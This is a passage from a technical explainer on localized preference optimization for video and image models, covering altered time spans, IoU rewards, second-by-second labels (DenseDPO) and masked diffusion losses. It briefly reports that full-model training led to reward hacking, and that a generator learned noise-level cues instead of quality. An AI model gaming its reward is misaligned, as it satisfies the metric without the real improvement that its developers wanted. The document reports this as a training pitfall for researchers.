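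For each record, a program randomly chooses whether to alter the times or the text. To alter the times, it can shift a span, add or delete an event, or merge several events into one. To alter the text, it either has a language model distort an important detail or repeats the previous event's description, a common fault in video-language models. The altered answer becomes the rejected one.

Suppose the correct answer is that a man picks up a bag between 12.3 and 15.6 seconds, and the program changes the span to 23.5–46.1 seconds. The spans last 3.3 and 22.6 seconds and do not overlap, so their IoU is $0/25.9 = 0$. If the program had instead shifted the span by one second, to 13.3–16.6, the two spans would overlap for 2.3 seconds and together cover 4.3 seconds, giving an IoU of about 0.53.

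Suppose the correct answer's log-probability is −12 for the text and −2 for the time span. If the rejected answer has the same text but the wrong times, its parts might be −12 and −9, so the whole difference of 7 comes from the span. Likewise, if only the text is wrong, the difference comes from the text. If both are wrong, the loss depends only on the total difference, so training can lower it by improving the text without improving the times. Changing only the text or only the times in each rejected answer prevents this.

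The separation is imperfect because the model first locates the event, then writes its description using visual information from the frames it selected. A wrong span can therefore also affect the probability of the words that follow.

The same approach shows which frames receive the correction. Write $s_t$ for the similarity of frame $t$ to the event. In the difference between the logarithms of two span probabilities, every frame that both spans include, or both leave out, cancels:

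$$\log p_{\text{correct}} - \log p_{\text{altered}} = \sum_{t \in A} \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} - \sum_{t \in B} \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

Here $A$ contains the frames that are only in the correct span, and $B$ the frames only in the altered one. The model uses one frame per second. If the frames fall on whole seconds, changing the span to 23.5–46.1 leaves three frames in $A$ and 23 in $B$. The one-second shift leaves only frame 13 in $A$ and frame 16 in $B$, so training adjusts just the edges of the event.

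A large error is not necessarily better for training. Suppose the model is already slightly right, with a similarity of 0.6 for frames in the event and 0.4 for all others. Each remaining frame then contributes $\log 1.5 \approx 0.405$ to the difference, for a total of 10.5 for the distant span and 0.81 for the one-second shift. The loss printed by Zeng and colleagues has no reference model and no $\beta$, so the factor $c$ that sets the strength of the update is about 0.00003 for the distant span and 0.31 for the near one. At 0.00003, the distant span barely changes the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factors would be 0.26 and 0.48, so it helps to check whether the code uses $\beta$ before choosing how far to shift the times.

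The method raised the average F1 score on locating events from 39.5 to 42.3. F1 combines the share of predicted events that are correct with the share of true events that the model finds. On captioning tasks, F1 rose from 35.0 to 37.5, but the similarity of the descriptions to the reference text rose only from 21.2 to 21.8. If the span term works, times should improve more than words, as they did here. But Zeng and colleagues only compare training with and without the whole method, and do not run ordinary DPO on the same pairs, so the contribution of the span term is unknown.

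The times in the source data also limit the boundary errors the program can create. In the mango record, the last step lies entirely within the one before it. If the program merged these two steps, the new span would be 120–128 seconds, the same as the earlier step's, so the merge would only leave out the words "enjoy your mangoes" instead of creating the intended boundary error.

### Ranking descriptions of an image region

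A program can also score errors that the model makes itself. *Spatial Preference Rewarding for MLLMs Spatial Understanding* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this with 10,000 images from Objects365, a dataset with boxes around objects. For each image, the program starts from one object and adds its nearest neighbours until the region contains more than four objects. The model then writes several descriptions of the region, with boxes for the objects it mentions.

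Each description gets two scores. The semantic score uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common form, to measure how well the text fits the region. To compute the localization score, the program takes each object in the reference list, finds the highest IoU between its box and any predicted box, and sets that value to zero if it is below 0.5. It then averages the values over all the reference objects. The final score weights the semantic score by 0.8 and the localization score by 0.2. The descriptions with the highest and lowest final scores form the pair.

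Before training, the program also corrects the chosen description. It removes boxes that match nothing in the reference list, replaces the others with the matching reference boxes, and adds boxes for objects that the model mentioned without locating. It leaves the rejected description unchanged, so the errors in it are ones the model actually made.

The reference list is not fully reliable, however, because it combines the Objects365 boxes with boxes from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches the image for the objects in the description. The program also adds the detector's boxes to the list of predictions. Suppose a region has five annotated objects and the description locates two of them, each with an IoU of 0.8, for a score of $1.6/5 = 0.32$. If the description also mentions a lamp and the detector marks a hat stand as the lamp, the false box enters both lists and matches itself perfectly.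 This raises the score to $2.6/6 \approx 0.43$, and the correction step can write the false box into the chosen answer.

Even so, the trained models locate objects more precisely. Ferret-7B can give boxes in its answers, and its accuracy at finding an object from a short phrase rose from 83.9% to 84.9% when a correct box required an IoU of at least 0.5. When the required IoU was 0.9, its accuracy rose from 43.3% to 52.2%, and the 13-billion-parameter version gained 4.1 points.

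The ablations use the looser threshold, where there is less to explain:

| Training of Ferret-7B | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 83.91 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen descriptions | 84.35 |
| Pairs ranked by semantic score only | 84.45 |
| Pairs ranked by localization score only | 84.25 |
| Pairs without corrected boxes | 84.41 |
| Full method | 84.93 |

Fine-tuning on the chosen descriptions provides 0.44 of the 1.02 points gained. Correcting the boxes and including the localization score in the ranking each add about half a point. These comparisons would be more informative at an IoU of 0.9, where the gain is large. The corrected boxes may well explain most of that gain, but fine-tuning on them might achieve much of it without any rejected descriptions.

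### When IoU can be the reward

When a program can score a location, turning the scores into pairs may be unnecessary, because reinforcement learning can use IoU directly as a reward. In a common form, the model samples several answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose the model gives four spans for the bag, which the man picks up between 12.3 and 15.6 seconds:

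| Sampled span (s) | IoU | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0–16.0 | 0.83 | +0.49 |
| 13.3–16.6 | 0.53 | +0.19 |
| 17.0–20.0 | 0 | −0.34 |
| 23.5–46.1 | 0 | −0.34 |

A preference pair made from the best and worst answers would leave out the span at 13.3–16.6, a useful near miss, and would not record how much better the best answer was. If the correct span is available and the task is only to find it, IoU contains more information than a pair.

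This changes when the model nearly always misses. If all four spans have an IoU of zero, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them, even if one is only a second too late. A pair with the correct span as the chosen answer still trains the model toward that span. This matters in practice because Zeng and colleagues' model reached an F1 score of only 14.4 on finding events in response to questions about a person's past experience.

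IoU also doesn't measure whether the text is correct. An answer can give the right span for the bag but wrongly say that the man put it down. A program could add a separate reward for the text when there is a short correct answer to compare it with, but for an open description, the most reliable judgment may be a comparison of two versions. Pairs are useful in that case, either for DPO or for training a reward model. They also suit methods like Ding and colleagues', in which the model gives no location and IoU can't be calculated.

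The methods also differ in computation, since pairs can be prepared once, while the reinforcement learning described here needs new answers throughout training. Qiu and colleagues compare their pairs with fine-tuning but not with using the same scores as rewards, so their results do not show whether pairs or rewards would work better.

### Whose errors the rejected answers contain

As with the scripted answers in VistaDPO-7k, a model may never make the errors that it learns to avoid. The VideoPASTA experiments give some idea of how much this matters, because Kulkarni and Fazli varied which model wrote the questions and answers. The figures are gains on Video-MME in points:

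| Questions from | Answers from | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | The model in training | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | The other of the two models | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| The model in training | The model in training | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the questions come from the same source, both models gain more from their own answers than from another model's. This fits the idea that a model's own errors are more useful, even when it is told to make them. The source of the questions matters more. When the models also write the questions, most of the gain disappears, perhaps because small models write questions about things they already interpret correctly.

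Style can also reveal which answer was rejected, since an answer written from sparse frames may be shorter or vaguer. Zeng and colleagues alter the times without changing the wording, but Kulkarni and Fazli have no control for style comparable to VaPR's minimal edits. Their Qwen2.5-VL still ranked only about 70–75% of the pairs correctly by the end of training, which is lower than one would expect if style alone revealed the rejected answers.

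Altered clips can also be too easy to recognise, a problem Wang and colleagues suspected with unrelated images. When Ding and colleagues used only alterations that made the clip look very different, the loss fell quickly but the hallucination score rose by just 0.2 points.

TPO might discourage a model from saying that a video doesn't show the answer. This is often the best response when the relevant segment is missing, but TPO could use it as the rejected answer. Kulkarni and Fazli tested this risk indirectly with unanswerable questions about 100 videos. GPT-4o wrote the questions and graded the answers. On temporal questions, TPO raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL correctly declined to answer from 35.2% to 48.2%, compared with 49.7% for VideoPASTA.

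## Judging generated video second by second

Annotators can mark when errors occur in a generated video, but the usual method of collecting preferences for a video diffusion model doesn't record these times. The model generates two clips from the same prompt but different random noise, and an annotator picks the better one.

### Why one verdict per clip misleads

Flaws in generated video are often much shorter than the clip. In a set of 600 clips from Chinchure and colleagues, the average clip lasted 6.5 seconds and the average error 2.49 seconds, and 484 clips had at least three errors. So two clips for the same prompt will often both be flawed, but at different moments. Suppose clip A shows a deformed hand in its fourth second, and clip B has faults in most of the other seconds. If the annotator prefers A, DPO raises the probability of all of A, including the deformed hand.

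If the annotator can't decide which video is better, the pair is a tie and ordinary DPO can't use it. For *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025), people compared 30,000 pairs of five-second clips, with two labellers per pair and a reviewer to correct mistakes. Only about 10,000 pairs had a winner. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) also required a clear difference and a good winner, and only 10.9% of the labelled data met that standard.

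Annotators who judge whole clips also tend to favor those with less motion. Generators are good at clean, slow footage but tend to make visible mistakes when a lot moves. For example, one clip may show a dancer who is flawless but almost still, while another shows the dancing that the prompt asked for but with a distorted leg. Annotators often choose the first, and DPO then teaches the model to generate less motion. Wu and colleagues measured this on MotionBench, their own set of 419 prompts about people in action. The dynamic degree, an automatic score for the amount of motion, fell from 83.69 before training to 72.55 after ordinary DPO.

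Other groups have found the same conflict. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a strong negative correlation between motion and visual quality in preference scores. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes near-static output as a common way for generators to avoid deformations.

Reward models can inherit the bias. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen version of each by repeating one frame for the full five seconds. The reward model VisionReward preferred the frozen version 68–71% of the time, depending on which frame they repeated, while another reward model, VideoReward, preferred it only 18–20% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that VisionReward learned from human judgments how much weight to give each aspect of quality, whereas VideoReward averages the aspects.

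Two methods counter the bias without time marks, though neither gives the generator information about when a clip goes wrong. Yang and colleagues change the weights in the DPO loss so that a winning clip with little motion counts for less. *Diffusion-APO* adds about 10,000 artificially slowed clips to the training data of its ranking models, so that they learn to account for the speed and amount of motion.

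### Two noisy copies of one real video

Wu and colleagues instead make pairs in which both clips move in the same way. They start from a real video $x$ with a caption and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon$$

The generator denoises two copies of a real video, each with different noise added. The noise level $\eta$ is between 0.65 and 0.8. At 0.75, the starting point is one quarter video and three quarters noise, and the generator skips the first quarter of its usual steps. Those early steps normally set the layout and large movements, so both copies keep these from the real video, and neither can be preferred just because it has less movement. The copies still differ in details such as fingers and faces.

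Both copies of a pair need the same noise level. When Wu and colleagues used different levels, the copy with less noise usually won. The DPO loss fell quickly in training, but the generated videos did not improve. The researchers suspect the model had learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level.

StructuralDPO, a method from Wu and colleagues, trains on matched pairs with one verdict per pair. It preserves motion better than ordinary DPO but gives lower visual quality. One likely reason is that the pairs are less varied. Another is a form of likelihood displacement. Large parts of the two copies in a pair are almost identical and close to the real video. Training pushes the model toward the winner and away from the loser, and these pushes should cancel in the shared areas. But if the model's error there is larger for the loser, the push away is stronger, and the model moves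 away from content that is close to the real video.

To check this, Wu and colleagues blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each of 5,195 real images. They then compared the image generator Flux-dev's errors outside the patch with and without the blur. Blurring the patch increased these errors, and stronger blur increased them more, although nothing outside the patch had changed. This shows that the condition for displacement exists, but it doesn't show the resulting damage, because they did not train Flux-dev.

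Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, tracked a video model during training. Late in the run, its error on the preferred clips rose above the reference model's. A penalty modelled on DPO-Positive prevented this.

### The loss for segment labels

Because the two copies move together, each second of one corresponds to the same second of the other. Wu and colleagues cut both into one-second segments, and annotators decide which copy is better in each segment or mark a tie. The labels show when one copy is worse than the other, but not what is wrong with it or where in the frame the fault is. The masks in *Mind the Generative Details* do show where, and they confine the loss to damaged regions.

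As in Diffusion-DPO, the reward depends on prediction errors. Write $s(x)_f$ for the trained model's error on segment $f$ minus the reference model's error, so that a negative value means the model has become better at generating that segment. The label $l_f$ is $+1$ if copy A is better, $-1$ if copy B is better and 0 for a tie. The loss for a pair with $F$ segments is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(-\beta \sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f \big[s(x^A)_f - s(x^B)_f\big]\right)$$

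Here is an example with invented errors and $\beta = 500$, the value that Wu and colleagues use:

| Second | Better copy | Label | $s(x^A)_f - s(x^B)_f$ | Contribution to the sum, times $-\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | −0.0010 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | +1 | −0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Tie | 0 | −0.0008 | 0 |
| 4 | B | −1 | −0.0006 | −0.3 |
| 5 | A | +1 | −0.0002 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. So far, the model has shifted towards A in every second. This was a mistake in the fourth second, where A has the deformed hand, and the negative contribution there raises the loss. The next update pushes the model towards A in seconds 1, 2 and 5 and towards B in second 4, and it ignores second 3. A single verdict for A would push the model towards A in all five seconds. Over 60% of the pairs in the dataset have both winning and losing segments,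 as this one does.

With the sum inside the logistic function, a single factor still scales the update for the whole pair, as in ordinary DPO. In the example this factor is $1 - \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.38$, so the fourth second gets no extra weight even though the model ranks it wrongly.

The pseudocode in the appendix instead calculates a separate logistic loss for each frame that isn't tied, then averages them. With one value per second, the four losses would be 0.474, 0.598, 0.854 and 0.644, averaging 0.643. (The pseudocode also halves $\beta$, which these figures ignore.) The factor would then be 0.38 for the first second and 0.57 for the fourth, so training would correct the model most strongly where it is wrong. The appendix text also describes the loss as an average over the parts without ties, so this may well be the version behind the results. Someone who implements the formula in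 the main text would get a somewhat different method.

### Results with human labels

Wu and colleagues labelled 10,000 of the matched pairs second by second, which took about as much annotation time as 30,000 single verdicts. Each pair therefore took roughly three times as long to label as a pair with one verdict. Since it received five verdicts, each one took about 60% as long as a single verdict on a whole pair.

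They describe this as one third of the labelled data, which is true of the number of videos but overstates the difference in training data. Removing ties leaves about 10,000 of the 30,000 ordinary pairs for training. Of the 10,000 pairs with segment labels, more than 80%, or over 8,000, remain because they have at least one segment with a winner.

These are the scores on MotionBench. Higher is better, except that more motion is desirable only up to a point:

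| Training | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Motion smoothness | Text alignment | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 56.26 | 93.56 | 0.261 | 0.154 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 61.20 | 97.43 | 0.355 | 0.239 |
| StructuralDPO | 79.95 | 59.84 | 97.11 | 0.347 | 0.229 |
| DenseDPO | 84.73 | 61.52 | 97.33 | 0.359 | 0.232 |

DenseDPO keeps the original amount of motion and otherwise does about as well as ordinary DPO. In a user study, people also saw more motion in DenseDPO's videos than in ordinary DPO's, and rated the two methods about equally in other respects.

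Much of the recovered motion comes from the matched pairs rather than the segment labels. StructuralDPO regains 7.4 of the 12.2 points in dynamic degree that separate ordinary DPO from DenseDPO, and 4.4 of 5.1 points on VideoJAM-bench, a second set of 128 prompts. The dynamic degree is therefore good evidence for how Wu and colleagues make their pairs, but weaker evidence for the value of judging each second.

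### The same labels without their times

Wu and colleagues tested what the times contribute by running a kind of control that VistaDPO lacks. They reduced the segment labels of each pair to one verdict by majority vote and trained on that verdict. In the example above, A would win by three votes to one. The judgements are the same as in DenseDPO, but the loss contains no information about when each copy was better.

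The control is in the third row of this table, with several other variants of the labels. All the scores are from VideoJAM-bench:

| Labels | Imaging quality | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.85 | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 |
| One verdict per clip (StructuralDPO) | 59.78 | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 |
| Segment labels, majority vote | 59.72 | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 |
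| Segment labels (DenseDPO) | 60.92 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 |
| 20% of segment labels flipped | 58.10 | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 |
| 40% of segment labels flipped | 55.42 | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 |
| Half as many segment labels | 56.13 | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 |
| Twice as many segment labels | 62.02 | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 |

After the majority vote, the advantage over StructuralDPO almost disappears. The advantage therefore can't come simply from annotators judging short segments more carefully, because that would have improved the majority verdicts too. This is the clearest evidence so far that the location of a mark helps in itself. DenseDPO scores higher than the control on all ten measures that Wu and colleagues report, including dynamic degree.

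The effect is fairly small compared with that of preference training as a whole. Visual quality rises by 0.184 with DenseDPO and by 0.150 with the majority verdicts, which is 82% of the gain. For temporal consistency, the majority verdicts give 91% of the gain. The paper reports a single result per setting and doesn't indicate how much the scores vary between training runs.

The control also differs from DenseDPO in two ways at once. Applying the majority verdict to every second trains the model towards the worse copy in seconds where the overall loser was better, and towards the overall winner in seconds that were ties. Applying the verdict only to seconds without a tie would separate the two effects. A stricter test of location would shuffle the labels among the five seconds of each pair, which would keep the number of wins, losses and ties but assign them to the wrong moments.

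### Wrong labels, fewer labels and shorter segments

DenseDPO tolerates some wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, visual quality falls only from 0.376 to 0.368, though imaging quality loses more than half of its gain. With 40% flipped, imaging quality is slightly below the untrained model's.

The model keeps 73% of its gain in temporal consistency even when 40% of the labels are flipped, which leaves only 60% correct. A weak signal may be enough for most of this gain, or some of it may come from training on these pairs whatever the labels are. A run with half the labels flipped, which would make them pure noise, could distinguish these explanations.

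Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of labels may matter more than the quantity, because halving the number of labels does less harm than flipping 40% of them. But flipping 20% does less harm than halving the number on all four measures in the table, so the conclusion depends on how many labels are wrong. Quantity also matters, since doubling the labels gives the best score on every measure. With half the labels, DenseDPO falls behind StructuralDPO, which had about twice the annotation time.

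Wu and colleagues also varied segment length, using 5,000 pairs for each setting. Visual quality was 0.326 with half-second segments, 0.305 with one-second segments and 0.291 with two-second segments. The researchers chose one second because half-second segments cost twice as much to label and were not better on every measure.

All these models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and with early stopping. Training the full model was unstable and led to reward hacking. Wu and colleagues also suggest making matched pairs by generating both clips from the same starting image, which should allow more variety than noisy copies of a real video.

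### Models as judges of segments

Short segments are easier for models to judge, too. Wu and colleagues tested reward models and o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, against human verdicts. They left out cases that people had called ties, so guessing between the two copies would give 50%:

| Judge | Agreement on 1-second segments | Agreement on 5-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 71.89% | 59.65% |
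| VisionReward | 72.45% | 62.11% |
| o3, whole clip at once | 70.03% | 53.45% |
| o3, majority vote over segments | 70.03% | 70.59% |

o3 does little better than guessing when it judges whole clips. When it compares the clips second by second and a program counts the votes, it agrees with people more often than either reward model does. For each comparison, o3 received the frames twice, with the two clips swapped the second time, and a program recorded a tie if the answers disagreed. This check alone raised accuracy on segments by about 10%.

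Wu and colleagues then trained a model with DenseDPO on o3's segment labels. It scored 0.842 for text alignment, 0.368 for visual quality and 0.598 for temporal consistency, close to the results with human labels. But o3 had labelled pairs made from all 55,000 real videos, 5.5 times as many as the human annotators. The scores almost match those from 10,000 human-labelled pairs with 20% of the labels flipped, so the extra videos seem to make up for some of o3's errors.

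According to Wu and colleagues, o3 finds obvious faults such as distorted faces in one-second segments but misjudges complex movements such as a cartwheel, partly because one second is too short to show the whole movement.

Judging a single clip is harder because there is no matching copy to compare it with. Chinchure and colleagues asked models to list the errors in a clip with their start and end times. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had a combined score for timing and explanation of 0.148 when given the whole clip and 0.189 when given two-second windows, while people scored 0.508. The windows also had twice as many frames per second, which may account for some of the improvement.

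In *CaC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about 15,000 flawed clips with human marks and as many normal ones. The judge first processes the whole clip at four frames per second and returns a time window that may contain a fault. It then processes only that window, at eight frames per second, to decide whether the fault is real.

On a test with 500 normal and 500 flawed clips, CaC correctly classified 81.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.0%. The gap was widest for faults that lasted less than a second and covered less than a fifth of the frame. CaC found 70% of these and Gemini 21%. CaC's main weakness is that it classified about 28% of the normal clips as flawed.

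Training rewarded CaC for the overlap (IoU) between its predicted time window and the annotated one. Removing this reward lowered accuracy to 62.9%, a larger drop than from removing the reward for boxes or for the type of fault. The second pass receives only the predicted window, so if the window misses the fault, the model can't examine it more closely.

CaC can also help train a generator. Experts found faults in 29.0% of the clips from the video model Wan-2.1-1.3B. Reinforcement learning with a general reward model lowered this to 24.1%, and adding CaC lowered it to 17.3%. However, the generator receives only one number per clip, based on the probability that the clip is normal. The time marks make CaC's judgment of the clip more accurate, but the number does not indicate which second to change.

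### Finding the worst moments without labels

cIPO, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, needs neither annotators nor a judge. It adds noise to a real video once, has the model denoise it, and uses the real video as the chosen clip and the reconstruction as the rejected one. Du and colleagues also use real videos as chosen clips. Their loss covers the whole clip, while cIPO selects the part where the reconstruction is worst.

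To do this, a program measures the difference between the real video and the reconstruction in each latent frame, then finds the run of $K$ consecutive frames with the largest average difference. It restricts the DPO loss to that run. If the differences in six frames are 1, 1, 2, 6, 5 and 1 and $K$ is 2, the loss covers only frames 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues keep the frames consecutive because scattered frames would break up the motion. They also copy the first frame of the real video into the reconstruction, since the model reconstructs that frame especially badly.

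Selecting frames raised one automatic authenticity score by about 0.015 and another by 0.023 to 0.030 with each of the three kinds of rejected clip tested. The full method raised the first score from 0.804 before training to 0.876. Reconstructions alone raised it to 0.862, so they account for most of that gain. For the second score, frame selection contributed more than the reconstructions did.

Liu and colleagues compare their selection with an alternative they describe only as uniform sampling. If that meant random stretches of the same length, the comparison shows that the choice of moment matters. If it meant the whole clip, the benefit could come from training on short pieces of any kind.

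A large difference from the real video is not always a fault, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the difference may not match human judgement. If a dancer raises her left arm in the original and her right arm in the reconstruction, the difference is large but both movements may look natural. The method probably also tends to select fast movement, where small shifts in position change many pixels.

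Their comparison with DenseDPO is of limited use. They tested both methods on Wan-VACE, an open video model, and DenseDPO did only slightly better than ordinary DPO on the authenticity scores, but their version of DenseDPO used labels from a reward model instead of people. They also don't report the dynamic degree, where DenseDPO had its largest advantage, and their MotionBench is a different dataset from the one Wu and colleagues compiled.

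In a human evaluation of four models, cIPO won between 59% and 72% of the samples on each of six criteria, including 66% on motion. This suggests cIPO doesn't improve its scores by making videos more static, but the percentages are consistent with a total of only 27 to 29 samples per criterion.

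## Marking the faulty region in generated images and video

A segment label narrows a fault down to one second, but it still covers the whole frame. If a dancer's hand is deformed in that second, DenseDPO moves the model away from the stage and the lighting as well as the hand. Marking the faulty region in the picture can separate the hand from the rest of the frame.

### Clicks, heatmaps and ignored words

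RichHF-18K, introduced by Liang, He and colleagues (2023) in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, is an early dataset that marks faulty regions in generated images. It contains about 18,000 images, mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion. Annotators clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a hand with too many fingers, and separately on places that contradicted the prompt. Each click stands for a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image height, which covers about 0.8% of a square image. Liang and colleagues preferred clicks to boxes because clicking is faster and several discs can follow an irregular shape. Three people marked each image, and their discs were averaged into a heatmap, with a value of 1 where all three people's discs overlap and 1/3 where only one person's disc appears.

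The annotators also clicked on the words of the prompt that the image did not match. For a wrong colour or action, they marked both the word and the place in the image. For a missing object, a wrong number or a wrong position, their instructions were to mark only the word. If the prompt is "two cats" and the image has one, the record has a mark on "two" and none on the image.

Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the heatmaps, the ignored words and four quality scores. On test images with implausible regions, its heatmaps correlated at 0.56 with the human ones, compared with 0.51 for a simpler image network. For regions that contradicted the prompt, the correlation was only 0.21, perhaps because it is less clear where such an error is. The model found about a third of the ignored words.

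To repair an image, a program kept the parts of the heatmap above a threshold, widened them a little and used the result as a mask. Muse, a different image generator, redrew the masked area several times, and the program kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. The paper shows examples of successful repairs but doesn't give a success rate.

Liang and colleagues also used the predictions to select training data. Muse made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and a program kept the best one if its plausibility score was high enough. After Muse was trained on these images, six people compared it with the original version on 100 new prompts. The trained version won 51.8% of comparisons, lost 16.8% and tied the rest. This is a clear improvement, but the selection used one score per image and no heatmap. The clicks may have helped the predictor learn to score, but there is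 no version trained without them for comparison. Liang and colleagues left the use of heatmaps as weights in training to future work.

### From a critique to a preference pair

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, create preference pairs by editing generated images. In their method, RPO, the vision-language model LLaVA-Critic writes a critique of the image, and Qwen2.5-VL turns the critique into short editing instructions. ControlNet then carries out the instructions, redrawing the image while keeping close to its structure. The reward model ImageReward scores both versions, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen image and the other the rejected one. About 60% of the edits scored higher than the original.

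Zhao and colleagues also tried the marks from RichHF-18K. They had GPT-4o write editing instructions from several kinds of feedback and compared the rewards of the edited images. LLaVA-Critic's text led to the highest rewards, so RPO uses text instead of heatmaps. Locations could still be useful for editing, because GPT-4o received the heatmap as a second picture, which it may have interpreted poorly, and the heatmap marked contradictions with the prompt, which are the harder kind of fault to locate.

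The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Training pairs | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 20.33 | 0.2622 |
| 100,000 with human labels | 0.278 | 20.66 | 0.2650 |
| 200,000 with human labels | 0.364 | 20.74 | 0.2657 |
| 100,000 with human labels, 100,000 from RPO | 0.440 | 20.75 | 0.2663 |
| The first 100,000, relabelled by ImageReward | 0.391 | 20.45 | 0.2645 |

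The edited pairs look much better on ImageReward than a second batch of human-labelled pairs, but ImageReward also picked the winners in the edited pairs. Relabelling alone, without any edits, raises the old pairs' ImageReward score from 0.278 to 0.391 (last row). On the other two measures, the edited pairs are about as good as human-labelled ones, which is still useful because they need no annotators.

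RPO trains with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the whole image. It gets information about location only because the two images match wherever the edit changed nothing, so the pushes towards the preferred image and away from the rejected one should roughly cancel there.

### How a mask enters the loss

A mask can also act on the loss directly. First, a program shrinks it to the size of the latent grid. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each cell of that grid covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a malformed finger ten pixels wide is only two or three cells across. The program then multiplies the prediction error in each cell by the mask, which removes every error outside the region. Finally, it divides the sum by the mask's area, so that a small flaw counts as much as a large one. Write $e_\theta(x)_k$ for the trained model's error on cell $k$ of image $x$, $e_{\text{ref}}(x)_k$ for the reference model's error, and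 $M_k$ for the mask, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

$$s_M(x) = \frac{\sum_k M_k\,\big[e_\theta(x)_k - e_{\text{ref}}(x)_k\big]}{\sum_k M_k}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[s_M(x_w) - s_M(x_l)\big]\Big)$$

As in DenseDPO, a negative $s_M$ means that the model has become better at generating that part of the image.

Suppose a deformed hand covers 4% of the frame, or 164 of the 4,096 cells. In ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the hand has 4% of the weight and the rest of the picture 96%. With the mask, the hand has all of it. Now suppose that after some training, the chosen image's relative error minus the rejected one's averages −0.005 per cell in the hand, which is what training should achieve. Elsewhere it averages +0.0003, for reasons that have nothing to do with the hand. With $\beta = 500$, the results are:

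| Loss | Weight of the hand | Average difference | Times $-\beta$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 4% | +0.000088 | −0.044 | 0.715 |
| Masked, divided by the whole frame | 100% | −0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Masked, divided by the mask's area | 100% | −0.005 | 2.5 | 0.079 |

The whole-frame loss is above its starting value of 0.693, as if the model ranked the pair wrongly, even though it has learned the right preference about the hand. The mask removes the influence of the background. Dividing by the mask's area then multiplies the difference by 25, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 25. For a flaw that covers 1% of the frame, the factor would be 100. A value of $\beta$ that works for whole frames may therefore be too large for small masks. In the last row, the factor $c$ that scales the update has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.08, so further training on this pair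 would change the model little.

A softer version keeps the rest of the picture in the loss. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) weights each cell by $1 + \alpha M_k$, much as RLHF-V gives extra weight to corrected words. If $\alpha$ were 25, the hand in the example would have 52% of the weight. Adding a whole-frame loss and a masked loss in equal parts gives the hand the same share at the start of training, because half of 4% plus half of 100% is 52%.

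### A mask around an inserted object

*PhysInsert* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), called Place-it-R1 in an earlier version of the paper, uses equal parts of this kind. The system inserts an object into an existing video, for example placing a mug on a lake. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, plans how the object should behave and predicts a box for it in each frame. The boxes become a mask that first guides the generator and is later used in the loss.

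For each request, the generator makes five videos, and a model ranks them for physical plausibility. It does so twice, with the videos in different orders, and a program keeps the set only if both rankings agree. The best and the worst video then form a pair. This gave 13,000 pairs. An ablation on 100 test cases compares the two parts of the loss:

| Preference training | Object likeness | Aesthetics | Physical common sense | Physical rules |
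|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.494 | 4.09 | 0.75 |
| Whole frame | 0.469 | 0.528 | 4.10 | 0.73 |
| Whole frame and region | 0.493 | 0.531 | 4.17 | 0.86 |

The whole-frame loss provides nearly all the gain in aesthetics but none in adherence to physical rules. The regional loss raises adherence by 0.13, which is probably more than chance, though 100 cases aren't many. This fits the idea that a whole-frame verdict mostly trains the background. But Gu and colleagues report no run with a box in the wrong place, so some of the gain could come from the stronger update that a small mask produces.

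### A mask that leaves the object out

*InpaintDPO* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies the preference loss to everything except the object. The task is to generate a background for a given object, such as a product in an advertisement. The results often have the wrong scale, position or viewpoint. For example, a chair may float above the floor. For each object, an existing generator made 20 images, and 50 annotators picked two to four good ones and two to four bad ones, which gave over 10,000 pairs in total.

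The subject is identical in both images of a pair, so ordinary DPO raises its probability in the preferred image and lowers it in the rejected one. Li, Tang and colleagues blame these opposite gradients for the damage they observed. However, exactly opposite gradients would cancel and leave the subject unchanged. More likely, they cancel only in part because the push away from the rejected image is stronger. The same may have happened with StructuralDPO's matched pairs.

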